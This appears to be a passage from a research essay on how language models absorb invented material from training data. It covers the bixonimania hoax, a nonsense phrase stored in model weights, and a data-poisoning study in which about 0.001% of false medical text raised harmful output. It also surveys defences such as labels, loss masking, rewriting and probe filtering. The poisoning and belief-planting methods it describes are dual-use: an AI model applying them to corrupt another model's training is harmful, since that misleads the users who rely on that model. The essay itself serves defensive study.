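By this reasoning, a marker such as "suppose that" should limit what a model learns only if, across many documents, the words after it are a poor guide to other text. "Suppose that" partly meets this condition. One exercise begins "Suppose that a bakery sells 120 loaves", another uses 75, and neither number helps the model predict a report on the baking trade. But the 120 does help it predict the rest of its own exercise, where the baker's takings depend on it. Training therefore rewards the model for using the number within the exercise much more than it discourages the model from using it elsewhere.

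"For example" is a less reliable signal. It often introduces facts, as in "some metals are liquid at room temperature, for example mercury", but sometimes introduces invented cases. If the two were about equally common, the experiment with tags suggests that a model would ignore the phrase. If facts were much more common, the phrase could make a model more likely to accept an invented figure as fact. This comparison probably overstates the danger, because a model can use the surrounding text to tell the cases apart, which a random tag does not allow.

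The position of the marker should also matter. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the tag after the person's name, the effect disappeared on direct questions about names and was weaker on other questions. A tag there comes too late to affect the prediction of the name. In "Suppose a bakery sells 120 loaves", the marker comes before the figure and can affect its prediction, but "and then I woke up" at the end of a story comes after the events it marks as a dream.

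## Made-up material on the web and in machine-written training data

A marker that labels material as made up works only if the reader sees it. In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, led a team that invented an eye disease called bixonimania. The team published two papers about it, which included open statements that the work was made up. Chatbots described the disease as real, and later a medical journal did too. At least the earliest chatbot answers probably came from web searches, although many accounts treat the case as proof that language models absorb fiction in training.

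### Bixonimania, from blog post to withdrawal

Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show students how text on the web reaches a chatbot's answers. In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, an interview with Feltman, she said that most language models train on Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that a non-profit has gathered since 2007. She invented a university and a researcher because she expected models to give such sources more weight.

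The first text about the disease was a blog post on Medium, dated 16 March 2024. The team published two posts and two preprints (papers shared before peer review), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's report in *Nature*.

The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 26 April. Its abstract describes a rare condition that turns the eyelids pink, affects about 1 person in 90,000 and may result from blue light. A computer program supposedly detected it with 92% accuracy. In the results section, the team called this "an impressive feat as this entire paper is made up". In the discussion, they also described the disease as made up. They thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a lab on the USS Enterprise. The lead author's invented name,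 Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser".

The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and reported a trial in which people sat under blue light for up to 12 hours a day. It had joke funders and "made-up individuals" as participants, but did not state that the disease was invented.

Chatbots had begun to describe bixonimania by then. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

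In November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes. The paper mentioned bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition. *Cureus* retracted it on 30 March 2026. The retraction followed an inquiry from *Nature*, according to Tangermann in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. The authors disagreed with the retraction. The preprint server withdrew the second preprint on 10 April 2026 and has also taken down the first.

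### Where the chatbots found the disease

Copilot's answer probably came from a web search. In February 2024, Copilot in Bing ran one or more searches for a user's question and put the top results into the model's prompt (Microsoft, 2024). Bing ranked pages partly by quality and credibility, but this could not help much with a word that appeared on only a few pages, all by the same hoaxers.

The model's training dates support the same conclusion. Copilot used GPT-4, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo* page lists a knowledge cutoff of 1 December 2023 for that version, more than three months before the first blog post. Earlier versions of GPT-4 had earlier cutoffs. The cutoff is not conclusive, because a developer can add newer text in later training, but OpenAI is unlikely to have added a few pages about an obscure disease.

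| Answer | Probable source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April 2024 | Web search | It put search results in the prompt, and its model's cutoff was too early |
| Gemini, April 2024 | Web search | The first blog post was only weeks old |
| ChatGPT, April 2024 | Web search, or the user's own question | OpenAI's newest GPT-4 model had too early a cutoff |
| ChatGPT, 2026 | Web search or the weights | Newer models had cutoffs after the preprints |

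The user's own question is a possible source, because a chatbot may treat an unfamiliar name as real, as the chatbots did when Zhou and colleagues asked about QuarkNodes. This could explain some answers to questions that named bixonimania, but not how a chatbot produced the name when given only symptoms.

The first preprint was online for only the last five days of April 2024, and the second did not yet exist. Any chatbot answer from before the first preprint appeared could have drawn only on the blog posts. This also complicates the usual reading of the case, in which chatbots ignored plain admissions that the papers were fake.

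By 2026, made-up material in a model's answer could realistically have come from its weights. Stuff, a technology magazine, gives a cutoff of 1 December 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and early 2026 for Gemini's core training data. This may have been possible earlier. Zenken's *ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff Has Moved to June 2024* describes a test in early 2025 in which a version of GPT-4o with web search switched off gave June 2024 as its cutoff and answered some questions about events up to then. This is weak evidence, since a model's stated cutoff can be wrong, as OLMo's was.

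In 2026, ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was probably a made-up or fringe label, then a few days later described the disease as real. Different search results could have caused the change, as could the randomness in how chatbots generate text. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* also found that chatbots are inconsistent about when they search at all. Identifying the cause would require a record of what the search tool returned.

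Osmanovic Thunström mentioned both training and live web access in the interview but described no test that separated their effects. An entry labelled "AI generated" in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, goes further than the evidence. It attributes the answers to the chatbots' training data and the way they generate responses, without mentioning search.

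Researchers could test this directly with little effort by switching off web search and describing the symptoms to several models, some with training cutoffs before March 2024 and some with later ones. If only the later models named bixonimania, they must have learned the name in training. Researchers could also use infini-gram to search public training data for the word, since "bixonimania", unlike the number 120, hardly ever occurs by chance.

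The test would have given clearer results before the story became news. Many web pages now describe bixonimania as fake, so a new model could learn that it is invented, much as it learns that Hogwarts is fictional.

### How "made up" became "emerging"

The same case shows how a claim can lose its marker as people copy it. The preprint server's page for the first paper listed it under Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024) and gave its abstract, keywords and citation details. None of these contained the words "made up". A program that collected only this page would have saved what looked like an ordinary medical finding.

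The abstract contained a technical clue, as it put blue light between 500 and 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red. A reader needs some knowledge of physics to notice this error, but not to understand the statement "this entire paper is made up".

Even in the full text, the admission comes late, after the abstract, so it cannot affect a model's predictions for the abstract. It should also have less effect there than in the first line, judging by what happened when Krasheninnikov and colleagues moved tags to after a name.

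Banchhor and colleagues described the disease in one sentence, which begins "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". (POM stands for periorbital melanosis, the medical term for dark circles around the eyes.) They had also found that patients with severe dark circles spent an average of 6.6 hours in front of screens, compared with 3.1 for mild cases, so the invented disease was consistent with a real result. Someone who had read only the abstract or relied on a chatbot could have written the sentence about bixonimania, and nothing in the article shows which happened.

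The corrections were incomplete too. The notice in *Cureus*, *Retraction* (2026), refers to "a fictitious disease" without naming it, so a model trained on the notice alone could not connect it with bixonimania. The server's withdrawal notice, which still lists Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) as authors, names the disease in its title. Its stated reason, "fabricated and non-authentic content", means that the study was fake but leaves open whether the disease exists.

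| Text | Names the disease | States that the disease is invented |
|---|---|---|
| First preprint, full text | Yes | Yes, after the abstract and introduction |
| First preprint, abstract | Yes | No |
| Second preprint, full text | Yes | No, though it calls the participants made up |
| Article in *Cureus* | Yes | No |
| Retraction notice | No | Yes |
| Withdrawal notice | Yes | No, though it calls the study fabricated |

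Only the full text of the first preprint both names the disease and states that it is invented.

In the same way, an exercise can lose the word that marks it as hypothetical. In an invented example, a textbook has the line "Suppose a bakery sells 120 loaves a day at $4 each." A student quotes the numbers on a homework forum without the word "Suppose". A study site summarises the thread as "Bakery revenue: 120 loaves × $4 = $480 a day". Someone then asks a chatbot for an article about running a bakery, and the chatbot finds the summary and writes that a small bakery typically sells about 120 loaves a day. A web crawler collects the article, and the figure enters the next model's training data as a plain statement about bakeries.

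Nobody in this chain has to lie. Each writer keeps the part that seems useful, and "suppose" has no use in a table of results. The loss also builds up. If each retelling keeps the marker with probability q, then the share of texts that still have it after k retellings is

share = qᵏ

With q at 0.8, about half the texts still have the marker after three retellings, and about a third after five. A later writer who has only an unmarked copy can restore the marker only by finding the original. The formula assumes that every copy is equally likely to produce further copies, but writers may prefer a plain statistic to one with a warning, which would make the marker disappear faster.

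### Fifty thousand pages of invented statistics

Bixonimania was based on four short texts. A much larger experiment, described in October 2026, used about 50,000 web pages of invented statistics. AI agents visited the pages, and other websites linked to them.

A visit shows only that a program fetched the page. If an agent fetched it to answer a user's question, the invented figure was in the model's input only for that conversation. If a crawler fetched it to gather training text, the figure may influence the weights of a later model, unless the developer's filters remove it. A website's records can help to tell the two apart, because some developers give them different names. For example, OpenAI's crawler for training data is called GPTBot, while requests on behalf of a user come from ChatGPT-User.

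The links may matter more in the long run. Search engines treat them as a sign that a page is useful, so each one can bring more visitors. A writer who links to a statistic usually repeats it too, and that copy remains after the original site is gone.

Results like these also have commercial value, because companies want chatbots to recommend their products and buy tools to measure whether they do. Manic, in *ChatGPT Shopping Is Scraped Google Shopping*, interviewed an executive of Peec AI, which sells a platform that tracks the sources chatbots cite. They discussed a finding that GummySearch, an analytics tool that had already shut down, accounted for about 0.1% of all ChatGPT's citations. People who sell such services gain when chatbots seem easy to influence. Their figures may still be right, but this incentive is a good reason to ask for the server records and the chatbots' full answers.

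### A nonsense phrase in the weights

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has no scientific meaning, but it has appeared in published papers. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two errors. In the 1950s, a journal printed articles in two columns, and software that later scanned them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the other. Decades later, the phrase appeared in papers from Iran, probably through a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

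The researchers gave language models short passages from the original articles and let them continue the text. GPT-3 regularly produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase persisted in later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers thought the models had most likely picked it up from Common Crawl.

This is better evidence of storage in the weights than anything published about bixonimania, because GPT-3 had no search tool and only continued the text it received. But it may show only that the models could recite the phrase, since the passages led up to it. To show belief by the standard Slocum and colleagues used, researchers would also have to test whether a model recommends the technique to a biologist or defends it when someone objects.

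Nobody invented vegetative electron microscopy, even as a joke, so there was never a marker to lose.

### How much false medical text does harm

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much false training text it takes to change a model's answers, which neither case shows. They had GPT-3.5 write articles full of false medical claims, used these to replace a small part of The Pile, a public collection of text, and then pretrained models from scratch on the result.

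In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, after replacing 1 million of those tokens (0.001%) with misinformation about vaccines. The 2,000 articles this required cost about $5 to generate. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content than one trained on the unaltered text. Standard tests of medical knowledge did not reveal the difference.

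These amounts are close to what Slocum and colleagues needed to plant a false claim through finetuning, but half of their finetuning documents supported the claim. Alber and colleagues mixed their false text with about 100,000 times as much other text and still found some effect, which is a reason not to dismiss false text merely because it makes up a tiny fraction of a corpus.

The two results measure different things, though. Alber and colleagues found a small rise in harmful text about vaccines in general, not firm belief in one claim. The articles they used presented the falsehoods as fact, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of openly fictional text.

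A million tokens is more than a hundred times the length of the two bixonimania preprints combined, which makes it less likely that the preprints alone left a lasting trace. But false claims about vaccines appeared alongside a large body of accurate text, while for two years almost nothing on the web contradicted the claim that blue light causes bixonimania.

### Errors in machine-written pretraining text

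Developers also create some of the made-up text. Good human writing is scarce, so they have language models write additional documents for pretraining. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of related documents in an ordinary corpus, such as two web pages on the same subject. They trained a model to write the second document of each pair when given the first. The model then wrote many new documents, and the researchers pretrained another model on these and the originals.

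They also checked a sample of the new documents for factual errors. They found errors in 15.09% of documents at the smaller scale (200 billion training tokens) and 8.65% at the larger scale (1 trillion tokens). More training data therefore seems to have made the writing model more accurate.

About a third of the documents could not be judged true or false. Errors affected roughly 23% of the rest at the smaller scale and 13% at the larger.

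The third that nobody could judge matters most for worked examples and fiction. A checker can compare a claim about the capital of France with a reference work, but has nothing to compare with a personal story or a product review. If a model writes a blog post in which the owner of a small bakery sells 120 loaves a day, the post does not count as an error, even though the model made up both the owner and the figure.

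The error rate is therefore a poor measure of how much of the text a machine invented. The unjudged third may include harmless opinion, but it may also include documents with dozens of invented prices, ages, dates and quantities, written in the style of a factual report. A human author might have put a similar story under the heading "Short stories" or "Exercise 4", but a generated document often begins without a heading that shows what kind of text it is.

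One generated post about an imaginary bakery should do as little harm as a single exercise. The danger is greater if the model that writes the documents tends to repeat the same number in its posts about small bakeries.

### What a student model inherits

Researchers often call the model that writes training text the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The experiments by Slocum and colleagues in effect tested whether a teacher's inventions pass to a student, because a language model wrote all the documents about the planted claims. They did pass when enough documents made the same claims.

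In those experiments, the researchers told the teacher what to invent and removed contradictions. In ordinary synthetic text, the inventions are accidental, so what a student inherits should depend on how often the teacher repeats itself. If a teacher gives a thousand imaginary bakeries a thousand different outputs, the student will probably learn only the rough range. If the teacher writes 120 nearly every time, the same figure appears in many different settings, which the earlier experiments suggest is a good way to make a model learn and use a claim.

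Li and Liu's finetuned model put "USD 3.3 billion" into 37% of its summaries, whatever company they were about. At that rate, if a developer used the model to write a million summaries for a training corpus, about 370,000 of them would contain the figure.

Krestnikov's experiments with mathematics problems suggest that consistency also makes an error harder to detect. A teacher model's errors are likely to be more consistent than those of many human authors, because the same weights produce them all. This is an inference from small models, and the results might differ for a corpus that mixes several teachers with human text, or for synthetic text that a teacher has to base on a source document.

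A student model can also inherit traits from its teacher that no reader would find in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls, then had it write only sequences of numbers. After finetuning on these sequences, a student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally required the teacher and student to start as the same model, which suggests that training on the numbers moved the student's weights towards the teacher's and that the numbers did not contain a hidden message any model could learn.

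That experiment concerned a preference for owls, which is not a false statement about the world. But it does show a limit to what a developer can achieve by inspecting documents one at a time. A checker may find no error in a list of numbers, just as it finds none in a story about a bakery, and the student may still learn something from the numbers that the developer did not intend.

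## Labels, masking and rewriting that could keep the distinction

A developer cannot find every made-up statement in a training corpus, and deleting all the exercises and novels would remove useful text too. The developer can instead keep such text and change what a model learns from it by labeling a document, leaving some of its words out of the loss, rewriting it, or keeping only some of its claims. Researchers have tested all these methods, though usually for another purpose, such as protecting privacy or stopping a model from reciting books.

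### The same tag on every document

Slocum and colleagues put a short, meaningless tag in front of their planted documents and masked the loss on the tag. This made models mention a claim less often but left their belief in it largely intact.

A model trained on thousands of untagged documents about the drug Relyvrio can lower its loss by predicting Relyvrio everywhere. If each document begins with a tag, the model can learn to predict the subject only after that tag, which users never type. The tag and the ordinary web pages in the training mix together also made the model almost unable to name the claim when the researchers asked what it had recently been trained on.

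A similar tag on exercises might stop a model from mentioning 120 loaves in a conversation about holidays, but the model could still answer 120 when a baker asks about daily output.

The researchers also tried masking a longer opening, such as a summary of the document or its first third. Some of these versions weakened belief more than the tag did. That is a drawback for someone planting a claim, but it could help a developer who wants a model to learn from a novel without treating its contents as fact.

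### A warning at the top of the document

Slocum and colleagues also tested labels with a plain meaning. In one version, every document began with a one-sentence warning that it was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. In another, the warning also summarised the planted story and identified its false parts. A third version attributed the document to "Makebelievistan".

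These warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims, such as the false law of gravity, but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When the researchers asked the model whether it could trust such a document, it easily noticed the warning and recognised that the text was false, yet training on the text still taught it the claim.

This result suggests that "suppose" may not stop a model from absorbing a very plausible figure, such as the bakery's 120 loaves, as fact. However, the experiment used 40,000 documents per claim, and a marker might work better when a figure appears in only a few dozen exercises. The warnings also called the documents false rather than calling them examples or stories.

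Instructing the model to pretend worked much better. The researchers trained a model on invented chats in which the system prompt gave the false story, said it was false and told the model to act as if it were true. When they later removed the system prompt and asked about the claims, the model did not treat them as true. Putting the same kind of instruction before ordinary documents stopped the model from treating the egregious claims as true, but only weakened that tendency for the other claims.

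Slocum and colleagues suggest that the chats changed how the model plays a role but not how it normally answers. Another possible reason is that the system prompt already contained the story. A model that follows instructions could predict most of the replies from the prompt, so training would change its weights little. This can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the story and the belief still persisted.

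A developer could apply this to exercises by turning them into chats. The developer would put the bakery's figures in the instruction, tell the model to use them for the sum, and train it only on the reply.

### A tag that states the claim

Sutradhar and Roger put a tag before each document, stating the document's false claim. One tag stated that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had completely disappeared, and a wistful essay on its disappearance followed. They masked the tag and trained the model on the essay.

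They wanted the model to believe a claim when it was in the tag and be unaffected otherwise. To find suitable settings, they trained at three learning rates (the step size, η in Ren's formula).

| Learning rate | Belief with the claim in the tag | Belief with no tag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00006 | Rose | Stayed at the untrained level |
| 0.00012 | Rose to the same level | Rose |
| 0.00024 | Rose to the same level | Rose |

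After 64 steps, the three models were indistinguishable when the tag was present. Only the questions without a tag showed that two of them had absorbed the claims more generally.

A "fiction" or "example" label could fail in the same way. If a developer checks only that the model writes good fiction after the label, every learning rate may look equally successful. The developer also needs to test the model on unlabeled questions, such as a user's question about bakeries. The result also means that the same label on the same documents can confine a claim at a low learning rate but let it spread at a higher one.

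Ren's formula gives a rough idea of why. Each training step on a tagged document also shifts the answers to similar untagged questions, by a smaller amount that grows with the learning rate η. At the lowest rate, the model apparently learned to use the tag before these shifts became noticeable. At the higher rates, the shifts were large enough to change its answers.

Keeping the distinction would be harder with a genre label than with this tag. When the tag states that the Great Red Spot has gone, the model can predict much of the essay by learning a general rule to continue in line with the tag, so it has less need to store anything about Jupiter. The word "fiction" doesn't specify what a novel says. To predict a novel about an AI called Mercer, the model has to store something about Mercer in its weights, and the label can only influence when the model recalls it.

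We also can't infer a suitable learning rate for pretraining from the one that worked here, because Sutradhar and Roger trained a small set of additional weights on top of a finished model, while pretraining changes all the weights over far more steps. It is somewhat encouraging that their model kept most of its ability to tell real names from invented ones after this training, whereas finetuning on a single false claim without a tag had damaged that ability.

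### Source labels during pretraining

Pretraining with labels is practical on a large scale. Gao and colleagues use a method they call metadata conditioning then cooldown. For the first 90% of training, the model reads the website's name before each page, and the loss covers only the page. For the last 10%, the cooldown, it reads pages without names, because users will not supply them.

A model with 1.6 billion weights averaged 55.7% on ten standard tests after ordinary pretraining and 56.7% with this method. Without the cooldown, when every page had a name until the end of training, the average fell to 50.3%. Mixing named and unnamed pages throughout training gave 56.4%.

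The researchers also tried labels closer to a genre, using a language model to describe each page in two or three words, such as "gaming forum" or "technology leader biography". These labels worked about as well as website names, with an average of 56.6%. Generating them took about 1,500 hours on graphics processors, roughly as much as pretraining the model itself. A label that only separated fiction, exercises and factual text should take less computing, since publishers and libraries already record which books are novels.

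Labels of this kind can also influence what a model writes. When the researchers gave the model a prompt containing only Wikipedia's address, it produced much less offensive text. The model had evidently learned to associate the address with a kind of writing.

None of these tests measured whether the model, when answering without a label, repeated claims from one kind of page as facts. The standard tests measure knowledge and reasoning, and each result comes from a single training run. If the cooldown, the last tenth of the training text, includes novels without labels, the model may also learn to treat their contents like any other text, with little training left to correct this. A developer could leave novels and exercises out of the cooldown, or keep the labels on those documents alone.

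Krasheninnikov and colleagues found, using random tags, that a model learns less from a source whose statements fit poorly with the rest of its training data. Labels might also work this way.

### Leaving the figures out of the loss

A label applies to a whole document, whereas loss masking can apply to single words. It gives each token a weight, w:

loss = − Σ wᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | preceding tokens) / Σ wᵢ

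Ordinary training gives every token a weight of 1 in the loss. Setting a token's weight to 0 masks it, so the model still uses the token to predict later ones but isn't trained to predict the token itself.

This table uses the exercise "Suppose a bakery sells 120 loaves a day at $4 each. Its daily takings are $480." The probabilities are invented, and each number counts as one token.

| Number | Probability the model gave it | Contribution to ordinary loss | Weight with masking |
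|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 480 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1 |

Almost all the loss on these numbers comes from the two that the author picked arbitrarily. They are unpredictable, so training a model to predict them teaches it nothing useful. The 480 is their product, so learning to predict it means learning to multiply. Masking the first two numbers from the loss avoids directly training the model to predict 120 after "a bakery sells", while still training it to multiply.

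Before masking invented details, the developer has to find the tokens that contain them. A program could look for numbers near words such as "suppose", but exercises also contain real quantities. A physics problem may give the acceleration due to gravity as 9.8 metres per second squared, and masking that would hide a fact. Later sentences may also repeat an invented number, so the program would need to mask the repeats or the developer would have to accept that the model may learn from them. Novels are harder still, because the characters, the places and most of the events are invented, and masking all of them would leave the model little to learn from.

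Slocum and colleagues provide some evidence that models can still learn a claim when only part of the text containing it is masked. They trained models on invented chats in which the assistant gave false information. Models trained on the replies alone, with the users' messages masked, believed the information less than models trained on both, but they still learned it from the replies.

### Masking at random to prevent recitation

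The nearest method that researchers have tested in pretraining masks tokens without regard to their meaning. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, designed the goldfish loss to stop models from reproducing copyrighted or private text word for word. It leaves about one token in every k out of the training loss, usually with k set to 4.

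The mask has to be the same every time a passage appears, because if different tokens were masked each time, the model would eventually learn them all. The researchers therefore apply a fixed calculation to the preceding 13 tokens to determine whether to mask the next one. Two copies of a news article on different websites then have the same tokens masked.

In an extreme test, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights was trained on 100 Wikipedia articles, 100 times over. It memorised 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss. A second test used a smaller model, pretrained on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. When the goldfish loss masked one token in three or four, the model was barely better at reproducing the passages than a model that had never seen them.

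When the model did start to recite a passage, it usually went wrong first at a masked token (in 81% of recitations with k set to 4). So a model often cannot supply a word that was left out of the loss, even after training on the passage 50 times. A developer would want the model to be similarly unable to supply the bakery's 120.

Random masking is still a poor way to get it, partly because it works less well on short passages. Hans and colleagues calculate the effect of masking one token in three, assuming a model predicts each memorised token with probability 0.999 and each masked one with 0.95. The chance of reciting 256 tokens perfectly falls from 77% to 1%, but for 16 tokens it falls only from 98% to 75%. "A bakery sells 120 loaves a day" is shorter than 16 tokens. Even with one token in four masked (k = 4), the number itself would also be left unmasked three times out of four.

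Rewording is also a problem because the mask changes with the text before the number, so a figure that many textbooks use would count towards the loss in most of them. The method is also meant to leave facts learnable. Adding Wikipedia to the training text raised scores on a test of yes-or-no questions as much with the goldfish loss as without it. A model trained this way might still learn the figure in an exercise without memorizing the wording.

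Masking a quarter of the tokens has a modest drawback. The model has a quarter fewer tokens to learn from, which the researchers made up for with longer training or larger batches. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that much lighter masking can be enough. It masked 2% of tokens in models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and tested them on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books. After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8-billion-weight model reproduced most of the passages almost exactly, scoring above 0.95 on a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect copy. The goldfish models stayed below 0.4, and they did as well or slightly better on standard tests.

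### Rewriting the documents

Masking leaves the text as it is. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, have a language model rewrite each document before training. Given an original x, the aim is a new version y that

passes a check, h(y) = 1, with the smallest possible difference Δ(x, y)

The check can be anything that a program or a model can test. The researchers at Google DeepMind tried two checks, one for private information and one for offensive text. For worked examples, the check might be that every invented figure has a marker in the same sentence, though the researchers did not test anything of this kind.

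The privacy experiment nevertheless resembles the bakery problem. The researchers put private numbers, such as driving licence numbers, into some sentences and the same digits into others as harmless quantities, such as scientific measurements. The rewriting model had to use context to tell them apart, much as it would have to separate 120 loaves in an exercise from 120 loaves in a trade report. Across 108 kinds of private information, it removed 99% of the private items, and 80% of its removals were correct. A commercial service that relied on separate detectors removed 53% of the private items, and 52% of its removals were correct.

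They then checked what models learned from the rewritten text. They invented 10,000 companies, each with a current chief executive, whose identity was public, and an incoming one, whose identity was private.

| Training text | Correct on public facts | Correct on private facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Names removed by detectors | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten | 25% | 0% |

The detectors removed every name, so the model learned nothing. Rewriting kept most of the public facts and none of the private ones. A developer would want a similarly selective result from a textbook, keeping the method for calculating interest but dropping the imaginary savings account.

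Rewriting also introduces errors. When the researchers applied it to 1.2 million lines of code, the model sometimes replaced harmless placeholders with new ones and occasionally overwrote a variable name, which can break a program. A model that rewrites exercises could similarly add its own invented figures.

In the worst case, rewriting a dataset takes about a third as much computation as training a model on it. Developers can reuse the rewritten dataset, and smaller models can do much of the rewriting. After finetuning on 10,000 examples, a model with 8 billion weights was better at removing private information than the much larger one in the main experiment.

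It is less clear what the rewriting model should write. Adding "in this example" to every sentence would bring the marker closer to the figure, but the warnings Slocum and colleagues tested suggest a marker alone may not help much with plausible claims. Replacing 120 with a letter such as n, or with a different number in each copy, would remove the figure.

### Training text built from checked facts

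SYNTH goes further and replaces the web pages altogether. *It's All Training* (2026) describes it as a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens, written by language models from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model writes questions about a passage. Another receives each question with the passage and a related one, and writes an answer with its reasoning.

Three features are relevant to made-up text. The reasoning includes symbols that mark how certain each step is. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to always give one. A program generates the arithmetic problems from about 3,000 templates by changing the values at random and recalculating the solution.

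Randomizing the values in examples is the simplest protection against stock figures, because no number then recurs often enough for the model to learn it as the answer. A developer would need to choose a wide range, because the model could still learn the range itself.

The researchers trained several models on SYNTH and asked them about 500 subjects from the Wikipedia articles. A model with about 600 million weights got 79% of the claims that could be checked in the article right, compared with 66% for Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on more than 200 times as much text. The comparison favours SYNTH because these subjects were exactly what it covered.

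The largest model declined to answer 67% of the time when asked about 600 subjects missing from SYNTH, compared with 20% for subjects it was trained on. When it did answer, its accuracy was 62% on the missing subjects and 82% on the others. A web-trained model with the same number of active weights declined only 7% of the time on the missing subjects and got 81% of the claims right, presumably because its training data covered more of them.

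The certainty symbols carried some information too. In the largest model, the average share of supported claims was 50% when certainty symbols dominated the reasoning and 41% when uncertainty symbols did. In the smallest, with 56 million weights, it was 17% either way. Training without the reasoning lowered the score on a test of common misconceptions by 9 points but barely changed factual recall. That training removed much more than the symbols, so the comparison does not show how much they contributed.

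The main drawback is that the models did worse on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps, and the researchers acknowledge that the articles set a hard limit on what a model can learn. They did not test whether the models stated any value from the arithmetic templates as a fact.

### Keeping only what a model already believes

A developer who has a trained model could also use it to choose text for finetuning. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this with biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The researchers had a model write about each subject and split the text into separate claims. They used a truth probe on the model's activations to check each claim, and deleted the claims that failed. They then joined the rest into a new text and finetuned the model on it.

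The table shows how many claims were correct in later answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, one of the three models. The reference articles came from Wikipedia.

| Finetuning text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Reference articles | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Reference articles, filtered by the probe | 66.9% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| Model's own text, checked against the articles | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
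| Model's own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

The text filtered by the probe contained more errors than the text checked against the articles, yet it produced the more accurate model. The researchers think that training on unfamiliar claims, even true ones, leads a model to make statements about things it has not learned. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar effect when they finetuned a model on new facts.

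Shorter answers account for part of the improvement. Finetuning cut Mistral's claims per biography from about 63 to about 10 and raised the rate at which it declined to answer from 1% to 29%. When the researchers kept the same number of claims but chose them at random, accuracy on biographies still rose to 53.4%.

The method has two gaps as a defence against made-up material. A probe rejects claims that are unfamiliar to the model, whether they are new facts or inventions. For Llama 2, the probe rejected every claim in the reference biographies. A probe may also accept a falsehood that the model has already absorbed, as happened with most of the claims that Slocum and colleagues planted. If pretraining had taught a model that bakeries sell 120 loaves a day, this filter would probably keep the figure and reinforce it.

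Sun and colleagues tested two remedies, stepping stones and discarding the largest weight changes. Both could be combined with any of these methods, but they limit how far a claim spreads and do not stop the model from learning it.

### A test with the same claims in three forms

A developer could measure how well a marker or remedy works by training on the same claims in different forms. The claims should be about ordinary quantities that few people report, with values that nobody has published. Each claim would appear as a plain statement in one version of the training data, in a worked example in a second, and as a detail in a story in a third. A fourth version would leave it out.

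Some claims are easier to learn than others, so each one should take every form in turn. With four groups of claims and four models, the arrangement could be:

| Claims | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Plain | Example | Story | Absent |
| Group B | Example | Story | Absent | Plain |
| Group C | Story | Absent | Plain | Example |
| Group D | Absent | Plain | Example | Story |

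Each claim should appear the same number of times in every form, at the same intervals and in documents of similar length, and the sentence containing the figure should change as little as possible. The documents should make up a tiny share of the training text, unlike the one-to-one mix in most experiments with planted claims. Repeating the test with perhaps 10, 100 and 1,000 exposures would be sensible, since a marker that works against a few exercises might fail against many.

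The developer would then ask about the claims without any marker and in new words. A direct question might be how many loaves a small bakery sells in a day, and an indirect one how much flour it should order. If b is the share of answers that use the planted figure, the leakage from a marked form is

leakage = (b_marked − b_absent) / (b_plain − b_absent)

A score of 0 means that the marker prevented the model from treating the figure as a fact, and 1 means that it made no difference. In an invented example, the model uses the figure in 2% of answers when the claim was absent from training, 42% when it appeared as a plain statement, 22% when it appeared as an example and 10% when it appeared in a story. The leakage score is then 0.5 for examples and 0.2 for stories. The measure works only if the plain statements have a clear effect, so the developer should check that before comparing anything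 else.

A second set of questions would include the marker again, for instance by asking what the bakery in the exercise sold. Without these questions, a model that had learned nothing from the exercises would look the same as one that had learned to keep them separate from facts.

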